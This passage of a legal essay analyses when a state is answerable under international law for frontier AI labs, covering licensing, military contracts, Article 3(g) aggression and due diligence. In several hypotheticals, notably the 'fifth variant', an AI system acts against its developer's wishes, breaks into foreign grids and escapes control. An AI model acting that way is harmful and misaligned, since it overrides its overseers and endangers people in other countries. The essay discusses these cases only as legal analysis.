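If the critics are right that the United States now effectively licenses frontier models, it is in the position of B in the first variant, which only licenses L. Whether the arrangement is really "voluntary" matters a great deal to Congress and the American courts, but a foreign government would gain very little by proving that it isn't, because even an openly compulsory license does not make L's work B's act.

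A drug regulator can keep a medicine off the market, but that power does not make the regulator the medicine's developer. An official who can stop L from releasing a model is in the same position. L has already chosen the data, the design and the purpose, and the official decides only whether L may release the result. That decision is B's act, whether the official allows the release or blocks it. If B approved a model that it knew to be dangerous, A could complain about the approval, or about B's failure to prevent what followed, but L would still be the model's developer.

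The first variant fails both tests. To show effective control, A would have to identify an operation that B directed, but a license only permits L to carry out an operation of its own. The case for overall control is even weaker, because a licensing ministry neither funds L nor helps plan any military activity.

A veto can become direction if officials use it to dictate what a lab builds. Suppose B's ministry rejects one version of L's model after another and makes clear it will approve only a version that can disable A's radar. L must then offer that version or nothing, and A could reasonably call that an instruction. Nothing reported about the American reviews looks like this. The officials wanted models to be less useful to hackers or available to fewer people.

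The June letter shows how narrow the attributable act can be. If a hospital in A had relied on Fable 5 and lost it overnight, the United States could hardly have called the cutoff a purely private decision, even though Anthropic chose to cut off Americans as well. But the loss of a service is not an armed attack. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ found that even a trade embargo did not breach the customary rule against intervention. The most forceful American control over a lab in 2026 kept a powerful hacking tool away from foreigners, which is nearly the opposite of what A would need to prove.

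Choosing who receives a model is a more active power than blocking its release. If B's officials put a hacking group on L's list of early users, the handover would be B's act. A could compare the handover to arming the contras, though that was not an armed attack either.

Officials were also involved in Anthropic's engineering. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company, working closely with the government, trained a filter that blocks the bypass in over 99 percent of cases. One could fairly argue that the United States directed this work. But the filter was meant to prevent hacking, and A would have to show that the United States directed whatever harmed A.

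In the same post, the company promised the government earlier access to important models, technical staff to work beside its evaluators, significant computing power, and dedicated teams for "shared government priorities". Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the license requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments. This is probably the closest thing to direction made public about American labs in 2026, because officials will help choose future work and the government could penalize the company for breaking its commitments. The published priorities are about security research and testing. If officials began picking foreign networks for such a team to disrupt, A would have a strong case for attributing that team's work to the United States, but it would need to know which networks they had picked.

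### When the army is a customer

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI signed another contract in February 2026 to provide AI on classified systems. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 (NSPM-11) directed the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also provides for joint research and help in securing data centers.

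In the third variant, B's army is a customer of this kind. Whatever soldiers do with a model in the course of their duties is B's act, because the army is a state organ. The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces used Anthropic's Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. That raid is attributable to the United States whether or not the United States controlled Anthropic. Likewise, if B's army used L's model to shut down A's power grid, A could claim that B had attacked it, and L would only have supplied a tool.

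That argument does not apply to L's own work. L would train much the same models for banks and hospitals if the army bought nothing. A cannot show effective control, because the army chose a finished product and did not direct the work that produced it. A also cannot show overall control, even if the army provides a large part of L's income, because paying a company does not amount to helping plan its military activity.

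Suppose a more specific contract, under which B's army pays L to build a model that finds weaknesses in the controllers used by A's power stations, and officers approve the design at each stage. L is then building that model on B's instructions, so A has a good argument that the development work is B's act. The rest of L's business would still be private. A's lawyers would learn more from the contract's description of the work than from its price.

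In the third variant, the choice between the two tests matters only if the contract also pays for a team at L that attacks foreign networks, which would be a much closer relationship than an ordinary purchase.

A person can work for both an AI developer and the state. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as reserve lieutenant colonels, including Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief. What such executives do as officers is attributable to the United States, but their decisions at their companies are attributable to it only if they are carrying out the army's orders there.

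In June 2025 Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who alleged that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the army and related bodies. But DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so an army institute can download one and run it without telling the company. A mention in a tender may therefore involve no act by DeepSeek. Proof that DeepSeek's engineers had adapted a model for a unit that attacks foreign networks would be much better evidence.

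### The Pentagon's threats against Anthropic

A government can also try to force a lab to sell on its terms. In January 2026, according to Lawfare, a site on national security law, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic's contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Lawfare reported that on February 24 Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government make companies fill defense orders, unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by Friday.

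It was doubtful that the law reached that far. Experts quoted in the Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* thought a company could object if it did not already make the product or found the terms unreasonable. The law firm Jones Walker saw the threat as an attempt to make a private company redesign its product's safety architecture.

Anthropic did not give in. By Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat, and it labeled the company a supply-chain risk instead. According to a court filing by Anthropic (2026), the Pentagon used two statutes, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. A federal judge in California suspended one designation on March 26. On April 8 an appeals court in Washington declined to pause the other, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US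 Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026) recorded that the Pentagon was still treating the company as a risk in early September.

A foreign government could use very little of this to attribute Anthropic's work to the United States. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic but did not invoke the act, so there is no compelled conduct to attribute. If he had invoked it and the company had complied, the United States would have been responsible for making Anthropic supply a less restricted model. It would have been responsible in any case for what its own forces then did with the model.

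### Does refusing the government prove that a lab is independent?

Anthropic may have refused government requests twice in 2026. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's version of the June dispute, which came from David Sacks. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and turned to export controls only after the company refused. Anthropic said the flaw was minor and that other public models had the same one.

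An open refusal is strong evidence against complete dependence, as the Bosnian Serbs' disagreements with Belgrade were in the Srebrenica case. Anthropic went further: it sued its own government and won in the first court to decide. An army unit could not have won that case, because the First Amendment protects private speakers from the state.

Refusal is much weaker evidence about a particular operation. A company could refuse to support autonomous weapons in February and secretly break into a foreign network for an intelligence agency in March. The effective control test applies to the break-in, so the earlier refusal would not be a defense. L and B might also stage a quarrel to hide their cooperation, though this is less plausible if L lost its contracts and spent months in court as a result.

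What happens after a company refuses the government also matters. In June the government got its way within hours, and the company later accepted new commitments. This shows that Washington has great power over American labs and will use it. A would say it also shows that Washington is in charge. But winning a dispute over the safeguards on two models falls far short of controlling everything a company does. Anthropic still chose what to research, whom to hire and what to train next.

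Cooperation also does not prove control. OpenAI did what officials asked in June, and its statement that it did so "at their request" makes the limited launch of GPT-5.6 fairly easy to attribute to the United States. Article 8 does not require an instruction to be legally binding, so the White House's insistence that everything is voluntary would not by itself rule out attribution. But the attribution would cover only the limits on the launch.

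### What Beijing can demand, and what it has demanded

Chinese labs have not publicly defied their government as Anthropic did, and A might take their silence as a sign of control. Chinese law does give officials extensive powers. Besides the general duty to support intelligence work, Article 14 of the National Intelligence Law lets intelligence agencies require an organization's help. If an agency used Article 14 to make DeepSeek break into A's networks, the break-in would be China's act. But the existence of this power does not show that any agency has done so.

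Party committees are another channel. Under Article 33 of the party's constitution, they discuss and decide major matters in state-owned enterprises, but in private companies their task is to guide and supervise the business in obeying the law and to promote its healthy development. On paper, then, the committee in a private lab has no right to decide what the lab trains. It may have plenty of informal influence, especially if its secretary is also a senior manager. A would have to show that the committee used this influence on the project in question. The committee's existence is very little evidence of that, but minutes recording a decision to start the project would be good evidence.

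There is better evidence that Beijing controls where AI researchers go. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Soon afterwards, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. These measures suggest that the state regards the researchers as valuable and their knowledge as secret, but they do not show that it tells them what to work on. The American letter of June 12 barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's own models, for a similar purpose.

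In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The company tried to train its next model on them, ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia for the training. This is state influence on training, the activity that A fears. But officials encouraged a choice of equipment, and the company dropped it when it did not work, so China could cite the episode as evidence that it does not control DeepSeek.

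China may well have closer ties to its labs than these reports suggest, since its government is more secretive than the American one and its press is less free. That is a reason for A to collect more evidence, but it doesn't entitle A to assume the worst that Chinese law would permit.

### When an official gives the order

In the fourth variant, an official of B orders L to do a particular task, and L does it. A then doesn't need a theory about the whole relationship between L and B, because the task is B's act under either court's approach.

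L's act would be attributable to B even if L objected to the order before obeying it. If L's chief executive protested publicly, the protest would help prove that B had given an order. A signed directive would be the best evidence, but a minister's phone call would be enough if A could prove what the minister had asked for.

The content of the order matters much more. Suppose B's defense ministry asks L for a model that can find flaws in industrial control systems by the spring. L agrees and chooses the data and design itself. The training run is probably still B's act, because L is doing the job B gave it. In the summer, L sells the finished model to a water company, which uses it to check its own pumps. Nobody ordered that sale, so it is L's act. In the autumn, B's cyber command tells L's engineers to use the model to shut down A's grid, and they do. That operation is also B's act, and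 it is the first of these events that could be an armed attack.

A would prefer to act in the spring, before any attack. If B had asked for a model built to disable A's grid, the order could help A show that an attack was imminent. An order for the world's most capable general-purpose model would be much weaker evidence, because B might want one for the same reasons as everyone else.

A single order does not meet the overall control test, which requires a state to help plan a lab's general activity. If state B gave lab L one task a year and otherwise left it alone, B would not be doing that.

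Nothing published by early December 2026 shows the American or Chinese government ordering a frontier lab to attack a foreign network. In the known interventions, the American government told or asked labs to withhold models, and the Chinese government dealt with registration, travel and chips. Governments keep orders to attack secret, however, so the lack of public reports is weak evidence that none exist.

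### Does safety oversight carry a legal price?

If control brings responsibility, a government might supervise its labs as little as possible. How closely it should supervise them is still debated. Days before the June letter, as Rozenshtein notes, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block models that outside testers found unacceptably risky. He also wanted protection against arbitrary decisions.

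Such a law would create very little legal risk for B, because being able to block L's work does not amount to directing it. The risk grows when officials make L's choices for it. An inspector in L's offices who reads its test results learns about the work but does not control it. If a regulator tells L to stop a training run, B is responsible for the stop. If the regulator tells L to remove some of the data and restart, A could argue that B directed the new run. Even then, B would be responsible for a training run, which is not an armed attack.

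The drawback could be real in an emergency. Suppose that in the fifth variant, officials from B's safety agency take over L's control room and keep the system running for another hour to study it. The damage done in that hour could well be B's act. If the same officials had ordered an immediate shutdown and it had failed, they would have directed only an attempt to stop the harm. A safety agency should therefore think hard before it takes over from a lab's engineers, but it need not be afraid to order them to shut the system down.

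Keeping away from the labs also has drawbacks. A government that knows nothing about L's work cannot stop a dangerous system, and A might hold it responsible for that failure under other rules. Less supervision also makes an accident more likely. It would make little sense for a government to accept a higher risk of blacking out a neighbor's cities just to have a better argument afterwards about who was at fault.

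Publishing the rules would further reduce the risk that a lab's work is attributed to the state. While the terms of the American framework are secret, China can suspect that the government assigns tasks to the labs as well as testing their models, and Washington has no published text to show in reply. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason given as "Because they're American companies". A foreign lawyer could cite that remark as evidence of state control, but it shows only that the White House wanted to see the models first.

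In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program to reach AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project. If officials in such a program set a lab's goals and directed its training runs, rather than only supervising the lab, another state would have little trouble attributing those runs to the lab's home state.

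## Does self-defense law have its own test of state involvement?

The control and ownership tests come from the law of state responsibility, and A would use them to show that L's acts count as B's. Self-defense law may give A another argument, that B's help to L is itself an armed attack by B. This argument depends on one paragraph of a 1974 UN resolution, and mostly on that paragraph's last few words.

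### What Article 3(g) covers

Article 3 of the UN General Assembly's *Definition of aggression* lists acts of aggression, starting with invasion. Paragraph (g) covers cases in which irregular fighters sent by a state, or on its behalf, carry out acts of armed force against another state that are as grave as the other acts listed. It also covers the state's "substantial involvement therein".

A state can therefore commit aggression by sending a group to attack, by having a group attack on its behalf, or by being substantially involved. The first two look much like the instructions and control in Article 8 of the Articles on State Responsibility. Substantial involvement could help A more, because a government can be deeply involved in something without ordering or controlling anyone. But "therein" could refer to the violence or only to the sending of the group, which would cover much less.

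Governments took more than twenty years to agree on the Definition. Wilmshurst writes in *Definition of Aggression*, an introductory note on the UN's legal website, that three committees failed before a fourth produced a text, and that irregular bands were one of the hardest subjects. The text was meant to guide the Security Council, which has rarely if ever used it. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states by themselves, so paragraph (g) might have stayed obscure if the International Court of Justice had not relied on it in *Nicaragua*.

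### Why arming rebels was not an attack

The United States defended its campaign against Nicaragua by arguing that Nicaragua had attacked first. It said Nicaragua was helping rebels in El Salvador, and that the United States was defending El Salvador and Nicaragua's other neighbors. Secretary of State George Shultz swore in an affidavit that Nicaragua gave the Salvadoran rebels headquarters, communications sites, training and supplies, and joined in planning their operations.

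The International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities (Judgment)* treated Article 3(g) as customary law and used it to explain what an armed attack is. A state that sends armed bands across a border commits an armed attack if the operation's scale and effects would make it one if regular troops had carried it out. But the Court excluded giving rebels "weapons or logistical or other support", which it considered less grave even when unlawful.

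The International Court of Justice accepted that arms had passed through Nicaragua to the Salvadoran rebels, on and off, between July 1979 and early 1981, but not that Nicaragua's government was responsible. Nicaragua's own witness, the former CIA employee David MacMichael, told the judges he was inclined to think the government had been involved during that period. The Court held that even if the government had taken part, supplying the arms was not an armed attack on El Salvador, even when the flow was at its peak.

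The judgment also limits who may respond. An ally may use force for a victim only if the victim has declared itself under armed attack and asked for help. El Salvador first did so publicly in August 1984, about three years after the American operations began. An ally of A therefore could not bomb L's data center solely on its own assessment that A was under attack. The Court also found that the American operations were not necessary, because they began months after El Salvador had beaten back the rebels' main offensive.

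The Court rejected the American claim of self-defense by twelve votes to three. Nicholas Tsagourias, a law professor at Sheffield, recounts two of the dissents in *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors* (2025). In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel* (1986), Schwebel added up the arms, training, command facilities and sanctuary he believed Nicaragua had provided, and concluded that this was substantial involvement and made Nicaragua the attacker. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sir Robert Jennings* (1986), Jennings argued that moving, housing and supplying troops can itself be crucial. If the Court excluded both this and "other support", he could not see what a government might do, "short of direct attack by a State's own forces", that would allow its victim to respond in self-defense.

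Jennings had a point. On the Court's view, a government could equip and supply a force that was destroying a neighbor's army, and as long as it neither sent nor controlled that force, the neighbor could not strike the government in self-defense. But the dissenters' view would have been awkward for the United States, Schwebel's own country, which had given the contras much the same kinds of help. Unless the American help was itself lawful self-defense, if such help made Nicaragua an attacker of El Salvador, it also made the United States an attacker of Nicaragua, and Nicaragua could have claimed a right to bomb targets in the United States.

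### Does self-defense follow the ordinary attribution rules?

Scholars disagree about whether Article 3(g) is an attribution rule or part of the definition of an attack. If it is an attribution rule, it determines when violence by L counts as violence by B. If it is part of the definition, A need not attribute L's acts to B and can ask instead whether B's own conduct was serious enough to count as an attack.

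According to a post on Völkerrechtsblog, a German international law site, the traditional view is that Article 3(g) reflects the customary rules on attribution, and several states have taken that position. One argument for this view is that if only a state can commit an armed attack, lawyers need a way to decide whose attack it was, and the attribution rules already provide one. In *Oil Platforms*, the Court required the United States to show that Iran was responsible for the attacks on American ships. Using one set of rules also avoids the strange result that A could lawfully bomb B over an attack but lose a claim for compensation because a court finds that the same attack was not B's act.

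But this view gives the words "substantial involvement" almost no effect. It also assumes that the Definition's drafters had the attribution rules in mind. Milanovic (2020), in *Special Rules of Attribution of Conduct in International Law*, points out that they wrote it almost thirty years before the International Law Commission finished its Articles. In *Nicaragua*, the Court discussed attribution at length when dealing with the contras but did not mention it when dealing with Article 3(g).

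Claus Kress, a German scholar of the law on aggression, would give the phrase "substantial involvement" a meaning of its own. Tsagourias reports that Kress likens it to overall control, the Yugoslavia tribunal's test. That test requires some part in the planning, so it does not cover governments that only ship weapons, which fits the result in *Nicaragua* fairly well.

The best reply to Kress is that the Court rejected overall control in 2007 and said that any special attribution rule would have to be "clearly expressed". It's hard to read "substantial involvement" as a clear expression of such a rule. Kress could answer that the Court was deciding who was responsible for a massacre, not who had started a war. That distinction is fair, but involvement and control still differ. A government that tells a militia where enemy aircraft are parked may be heavily involved in the raid that follows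 without controlling the militia.

Milanovic sets out two ways to read the paragraph. It might be a special attribution rule that makes the group's attack the state's own act. Or it might only define aggression, in which case the state is responsible for what its own officials did when they sent the group or became involved with it. Milanovic compares the second reading with paragraph (f) of the same article. Under that paragraph, a state commits aggression if it lets another state use its territory for an attack, for example by lending its airfields for a bombing, but the attack is still the other state's act.

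He is wary of special attribution rules because he sees no good reason to hold a state responsible for a group's aggression under a looser test than for a group's genocide. Reading the paragraph as a definition avoids that problem. On that reading, if B was substantially involved when L's hackers wrecked A's power grid, B would have committed an attack, but a bank robbery by the same hackers would be B's act only under the ordinary attribution rules. A critic could reply that the distinction helps B little, because A may bomb B on either reading, and that someone still has to decide how much involvement is substantial.

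Even scholars who want to keep self-defense narrow accept that involvement can be an alternative to attribution. In 2016 almost 250 of them, led by Olivier Corten, one of the strictest writers on the subject, signed a plea against abusive claims of self-defense. According to Milanovic, the plea allowed force against a state if a terrorist group's acts were attributable to it or if it was substantially involved in them, but not if it had tried to stop the group and failed.

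Tsagourias goes much further, arguing that Article 3(g) defines when a state is the author of an attack and that the drafters meant it to cover many kinds of complicity, including moral support and toleration. His main evidence is that "substantial involvement" replaced "open and active participation", which would have excluded passive help. In his view, the Court made "substantial involvement" redundant by requiring something close to control.

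Wilmshurst's account of the same negotiations is the best reply. Wilmshurst writes that governments reached agreement by limiting the text to sending organized groups, "rather than organising and supporting them". If that is right, Tsagourias wants to restore the organizing and supporting of groups, which the negotiators removed. Tom Ruys, a specialist whose work Milanovic cites, treats substantial involvement as less than sending a group but more than organizing or assisting one. Many governments stated their own interpretations when they adopted the Definition, so the drafting history may never settle the matter.

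A later treaty also counts against Tsagourias's argument, although he cites it in support. The African Union's defense pact, in force since 2009, defines aggression to include "the provision of any support" to armed groups that may carry out grave hostile acts. It also keeps the words "substantial involvement". If those words already covered every kind of support, the African governments had little reason to add "the provision of any support". The pact shows that some governments want a broader rule, but neither the United States nor China is a party to it.

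The most convincing position is probably Milanovic's second reading, combined with the limit the Court set in *Nicaragua*. B could commit an armed attack through its own deep involvement in L's violence, but supplying weapons or logistics would not be enough. Helping to plan a particular attack might be enough, though the Court has never said so. In its 2005 judgment on Uganda's war in Congo, the Court again discussed only whether a state had sent the attackers or they had acted on its behalf.

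### What governments have done with the argument

Governments have often accused a state of backing an armed group and then used force only against the group. In October 2001 Israel told the Security Council that Syria's financial, political and organizational help had directly improved Hezbollah's ability to attack Israel, but it struck Hezbollah rather than Syria. Iran accused Iraq of training, funding and sheltering Kurdish fighters, but attacked only the fighters. According to Tsagourias, Iran also attacked a group in Syria in 2018 that it said Saudi Arabia was supporting, but did not attack Saudi Arabia.

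Israel mentioned Iran's substantial involvement with terrorist organizations in its letter to the Security Council of June 17, 2025, four days after it began bombing Iran. This time, Israel was bombing the state it accused of involvement.

Tsagourias had defended a similar argument a month earlier, in the Lieber Institute's *Can Israel Target Iran in Response to Houthi Attacks?* (2025). The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had fired a missile at Israel's main airport on May 4, and Iran denied ordering the attack. Tsagourias found no evidence that Iran had ordered or directed the Houthis' attacks, so Israel had no case against Iran under the ordinary rules. But Iran had reportedly given the Houthis money, training, intelligence, drones and ballistic missiles while knowing how they behaved. He concluded that this made Iran the author of the attack.

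One government's wartime letter is weak evidence of what the law is, especially since Israel was also bombing enrichment plants, which had nothing to do with Houthi missiles. Still, A's lawyers could cite it as a recent example of a government making the argument to the Security Council while striking the supporting state. They would have to overcome *Nicaragua*, in which the Court refused to treat much the same kind of support as an attack.

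### Computing power, electricity, chips and guards

Tsagourias offers a test specific enough to apply the looser reading to an AI lab. Almost any kind of help can count, from money and equipment to toleration, but it must contribute substantially to the attack, even if the attack would have been possible without it. The state must also give the help deliberately, knowing that the group is determined to use it for armed attacks, but need not know about any particular attack. The Lieber Institute post admits that such a flexible standard is open to abuse.

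Suppose a team inside L has been using an AI system to cut power to A's cities, and people have died. B gave no orders and controlled nothing, but has been helping L in four ways.

- **Computing power:** The system runs on a state supercomputer that B rents to L at a discount. This is A's strongest example, since B is supplying the machine that carries out the attack and could presumably switch it off.
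- **Electricity:** B sells L cheap power, as it does to every data center in the country. The attack could not happen without electricity, but neither could anything else L does, and the discount has no bearing on the team's decision to attack A.
- **Chips:** B helped L buy its processors two years ago, before anyone on the team had thought of attacking A. B lacked the necessary knowledge then. A new delivery after the first blackout would be another matter.
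- **Security:** B's agencies protect L against spies and thieves. A should normally welcome this, because a stolen model could end up with criminals. But if those agencies knew about the blackouts and kept A's engineers from cutting off the system, they would be protecting the attack.

B's knowledge matters more than the value of the subsidy. A government that gives L billions to build a better model for hospitals does not know that L is determined to attack anyone. The known cases from 2025 and 2026 resemble this example. An American memorandum provides for help in securing data centers, and a Chinese state fund bought a small stake in DeepSeek. Nothing public suggests that either government thought it was helping a lab to attack another country.

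If B did know, the outcome would depend on which reading applies. Tsagourias would probably treat the rented supercomputer as substantial involvement, and A could then use force against B. The Court would more likely compare it to weapons or logistics, which would make B's help unlawful but not an armed attack. Bethlehem's seventh principle is stricter than Tsagourias's test because it allows force against those who take a direct part in attacks by providing "material support essential to the attacks". The supercomputer might qualify if L had no other machines that could run the system. Tsagourias objects that the principle leaves unclear whether the supporting state becomes the author of the attack.

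The test fits badly when the system acts against L's wishes, as in the fifth variant. B cannot know that L is determined to attack A, because L has no such intention. If B learned of the blackouts and kept the supercomputer running, A could argue that B's knowledge of what the system was doing should be enough. That argument would extend a test for armed groups, which choose to attack, to a company that is trying to stop its own software.

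### Is a lab an armed band?

Even on the looser reading, the sentence is about "armed bands, groups, irregulars or mercenaries", whereas L employs engineers and salespeople. A could argue that the word "groups" on its own would cover any company. But lawyers usually read a general word in light of the words around it, and here those words describe fighters.

The team that blacks out cities is a better candidate for an armed group. The Charter's rules on force apply whatever the weapon, so a team that kills people with software could reasonably count as one. L as a whole still would not, and B's help with L's medical research would not be involvement in the team's attacks. A might also have trouble with the word "sending", because the International Court of Justice spoke of sending armed bands to another state's territory, whereas L's team stays in its office and only its software crosses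 the border.

Under Article 4 of the Definition, the list in Article 3 is not exhaustive, but the Security Council decides which other acts are aggression. A therefore cannot avoid the wording by arguing that the list is incomplete. The United States and China could each veto a decision that helping a lab was aggression.

The group must also "carry out acts of armed force against another State", and these acts must be grave. This is a much bigger problem for A, because the work it most wants to stop is training. Even if B paid for the whole training run, supplied every chip, guarded the building and lent L half its engineers, A could prove only that B was substantially involved in a training run, which is not an act of armed force. By contrast, the Houthis had already fired missiles when Tsagourias asked how deeply Iran was involved.

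To strike before any attack, A would have to argue that L was about to use armed force and that B was knowingly helping it. That requires evidence of what L intends, which records of B's subsidies would not provide. Intercepted messages in which the team chose A's power stations as targets would be far more useful, particularly if they showed that B's officials had read the plan and kept the supercomputer available.

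## Is a state answerable for a lab it fails to stop?

Suppose B gave L no orders, money or computers, but ignored A's warnings that L's system was dangerous. L's acts are not attributable to B on those facts, but B may still have broken the law by doing nothing. States have a duty, known as due diligence, to take reasonable steps to stop private people on their territory from seriously harming other states. A state that neglects this duty is responsible for its own neglect, but not for the private act.

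State A may defend itself by force if state B attacks it, but if B carelessly lets lab L harm A, B normally owes A compensation and a change of policy. The main argument for using force in the second case is based on events in 2001, when the United States bombed the Afghan government for sheltering al-Qaeda.

### The mines in the Corfu Channel

On October 22, 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters near the Greek island of Corfu. The explosions killed 45 officers and sailors and wounded 42, according to *Summary of Relevant Aspects of Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (2016) by IILJ, a research institute at New York University. Britain argued that Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. The International Court of Justice found no adequate proof of this in its *Judgment of 9 April 1949*, and it never learned who had laid the mines.

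In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five, even though it did not find that Albania had laid the mines. It concluded that Albania must have known about the minefield. The Court inferred this from the circumstances, since Albania's control of its own waters was not enough to prove it. Albania had been watching the channel closely for months. The nearest mine was only 500 meters from the shore, and laying the field would have taken at least two hours. Experts sent by the Court tested the view from a lookout post on a moonless night and could see and hear a boat running without lights.

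Albanian lookouts reported the British ships almost two hours before the first one hit a mine, but nobody warned the ships. The Court did not attribute the minelaying itself to Albania, but it held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used "for acts contrary to the rights of other States". Albania had breached that obligation and owed Britain compensation, which the Court later set at about £844,000.

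B would be in much the same position if its inspectors at L's offices saw L's system break into A's power grid and told nobody. A government that supervises its labs closely will find it harder to claim ignorance, but will also have more chances to give a warning. A's argument is weaker before any intrusion. Albania knew there were mines in a shipping lane, where they have no peaceful use, whereas a government that knows a lab is training a powerful model knows much less about what will happen next.

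Britain also broke the law. Three weeks after the explosions, it swept the channel for mines against Albania's wishes, with an aircraft carrier and cruisers standing by. It said it needed the mines as evidence and called the operation self-help. The International Court of Justice unanimously held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty, though it accepted that Albania's failures were extenuating circumstances. It rejected the claimed right to intervene as "the manifestation of a policy of force", which only the most powerful states could use. Britain had not relied on Article 51, so the case did not test a claim of self-defense. Still, the court ruled against the minesweeping even though Britain had a good complaint against Albania and had fired at nobody, so a missile strike on L's data center would be much harder to justify.

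### How hard must a state try?

In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the Court refused to attribute the Srebrenica massacre to Serbia, but held by twelve votes to three that Serbia had breached its separate duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent the killing. That duty required Serbia to use all means reasonably available to it. It began when Serbia learned, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide.

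How much a state must do to prevent genocide depends largely on its influence over the people likely to commit it. Belgrade had supplied the Bosnian Serbs with money and weapons, and the Court had twice ordered it in 1993 to do everything in its power to prevent genocide. Belgrade could not show that it had done anything. It also could not excuse itself by arguing that its efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded.

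Evidence that is too weak for attribution can therefore still help A on this question. For example, B could do something about L if it can withdraw L's license, stop a subsidy, or use a golden share to block a decision. The more influence B has over L, the more the law can reasonably require of B.

A state breaches the duty to prevent genocide, however, only if genocide takes place. The Court also awarded Bosnia no compensation for Serbia's failure to act, since nobody had shown that Serbian action would have averted the massacre. It also cautioned that it was not setting a general rule for every treaty that contains a duty to prevent something.

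### From power stations to data centers

Some governments argued before the International Court of Justice that they were not responsible for greenhouse gases emitted by private companies. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the Court replied that the question of attributing the companies' conduct to the state "does not arise". States must regulate private polluters with due diligence, and a state that fails to do so is responsible for its own failure.

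The state's contribution can be an ordinary act, such as the Court's examples of granting fossil fuel exploration licenses and providing fossil fuel subsidies. On the Court's reasoning, B might breach its own duty in the first variant by licensing L carelessly. This is a duty of conduct, so harm alone does not prove a breach. A would have to show that B failed to take measures within its power.

If A could show this, it might be entitled to much of what it wants without using force. A state must end a continuing breach, which the Court said may require revoking the administrative or legislative measures that caused the problem. A could therefore demand that B suspend L's license or impose stricter conditions.

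It is less clear whether A could complain before any harm had occurred. The 2007 judgment made responsibility for failing to prevent genocide depend on the genocide happening. In the climate opinion, the Court said that a state can be responsible for a wrongful act "whether the act causes harm or not". The opinion is better for A, but greenhouse gases were already damaging the climate when the Court wrote it, so the Court did not have to consider an industry whose worst effects were still a prediction.

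In the climate case, the Court could also draw on emissions treaties and decades of assessments by an international scientific panel. Neither the United States nor China has accepted a comparable treaty on the dangers of advanced AI, and experts still disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are, so the Court would have few standards for judging B's conduct.

### Do governments already have to control dangerous AI?

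Hong Kong law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that states must regulate AI because it might cause human extinction, even though scientists disagree on the probability. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a government should not postpone preventive measures against a grave danger merely because the evidence is incomplete. They consider this a general principle of international law and apply it through the right to life, which requires governments to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them.

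Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the exact legal content of the precautionary principle is debated. In its climate opinion, the Court used precaution as a guide to interpreting other obligations rather than as a separate duty. Even so, if B must exercise due diligence anyway, precaution could help A by making it harder for B to excuse years of inaction by citing scientific uncertainty.

The right to life is an awkward basis for a claim by one great power against another. Human rights treaties mainly require a government to protect people on its territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction, so B's duty to its own citizens is much clearer than its duty to A's. China has signed but not ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights, and the United States, which has ratified it, has long denied that it applies outside American territory.

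State practice is also a problem for the professors' argument. They complain that existing laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, do not confront the risk of extinction, and they offer this as a reason to recognize an international duty. But if hardly any government regulates AI to address that risk, a skeptic can reply that governments do not believe the law requires them to. Their argument is more convincing as a case for what the duty of due diligence should cover than as a description of what states have accepted.

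Rohit Gupta makes a more modest argument in *Who Let the Bots Out* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). He considers a fully autonomous system that exceeds its mandate. He points out that the attribution rules assume a human being behind the conduct, so he relies instead on the state's duty not to let its territory be used to harm others. This fits the fifth variant, in which L's system acts abroad against L's wishes. A would need to prove what B had failed to do, but not whose act the intrusion was.

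Gupta admits that B would have several defenses. It could argue that it had made its best efforts, or that nobody could have foreseen what such an opaque system would do. The law on cross-border harm also deals largely with physical consequences, so a blackout that kills hospital patients fits it better than the loss of a bank's records. But he thinks a state would at least have to show that it had some regulation.

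Anthropic's disclosure in October 2026 has since made it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen an intrusion. The United States and China could both cite their own rules or reviews, but these mostly cover model releases, so A would do best to ask what B had done about L's unreleased models.

Even if B had a duty to regulate, that would not mean it had to stop L's work. Suppose B's regulators tested L's model competently, required stronger safeguards and allowed L to continue. If the model later escaped, B might have made a terrible mistake without breaching its duty.

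### When a state takes over a private act

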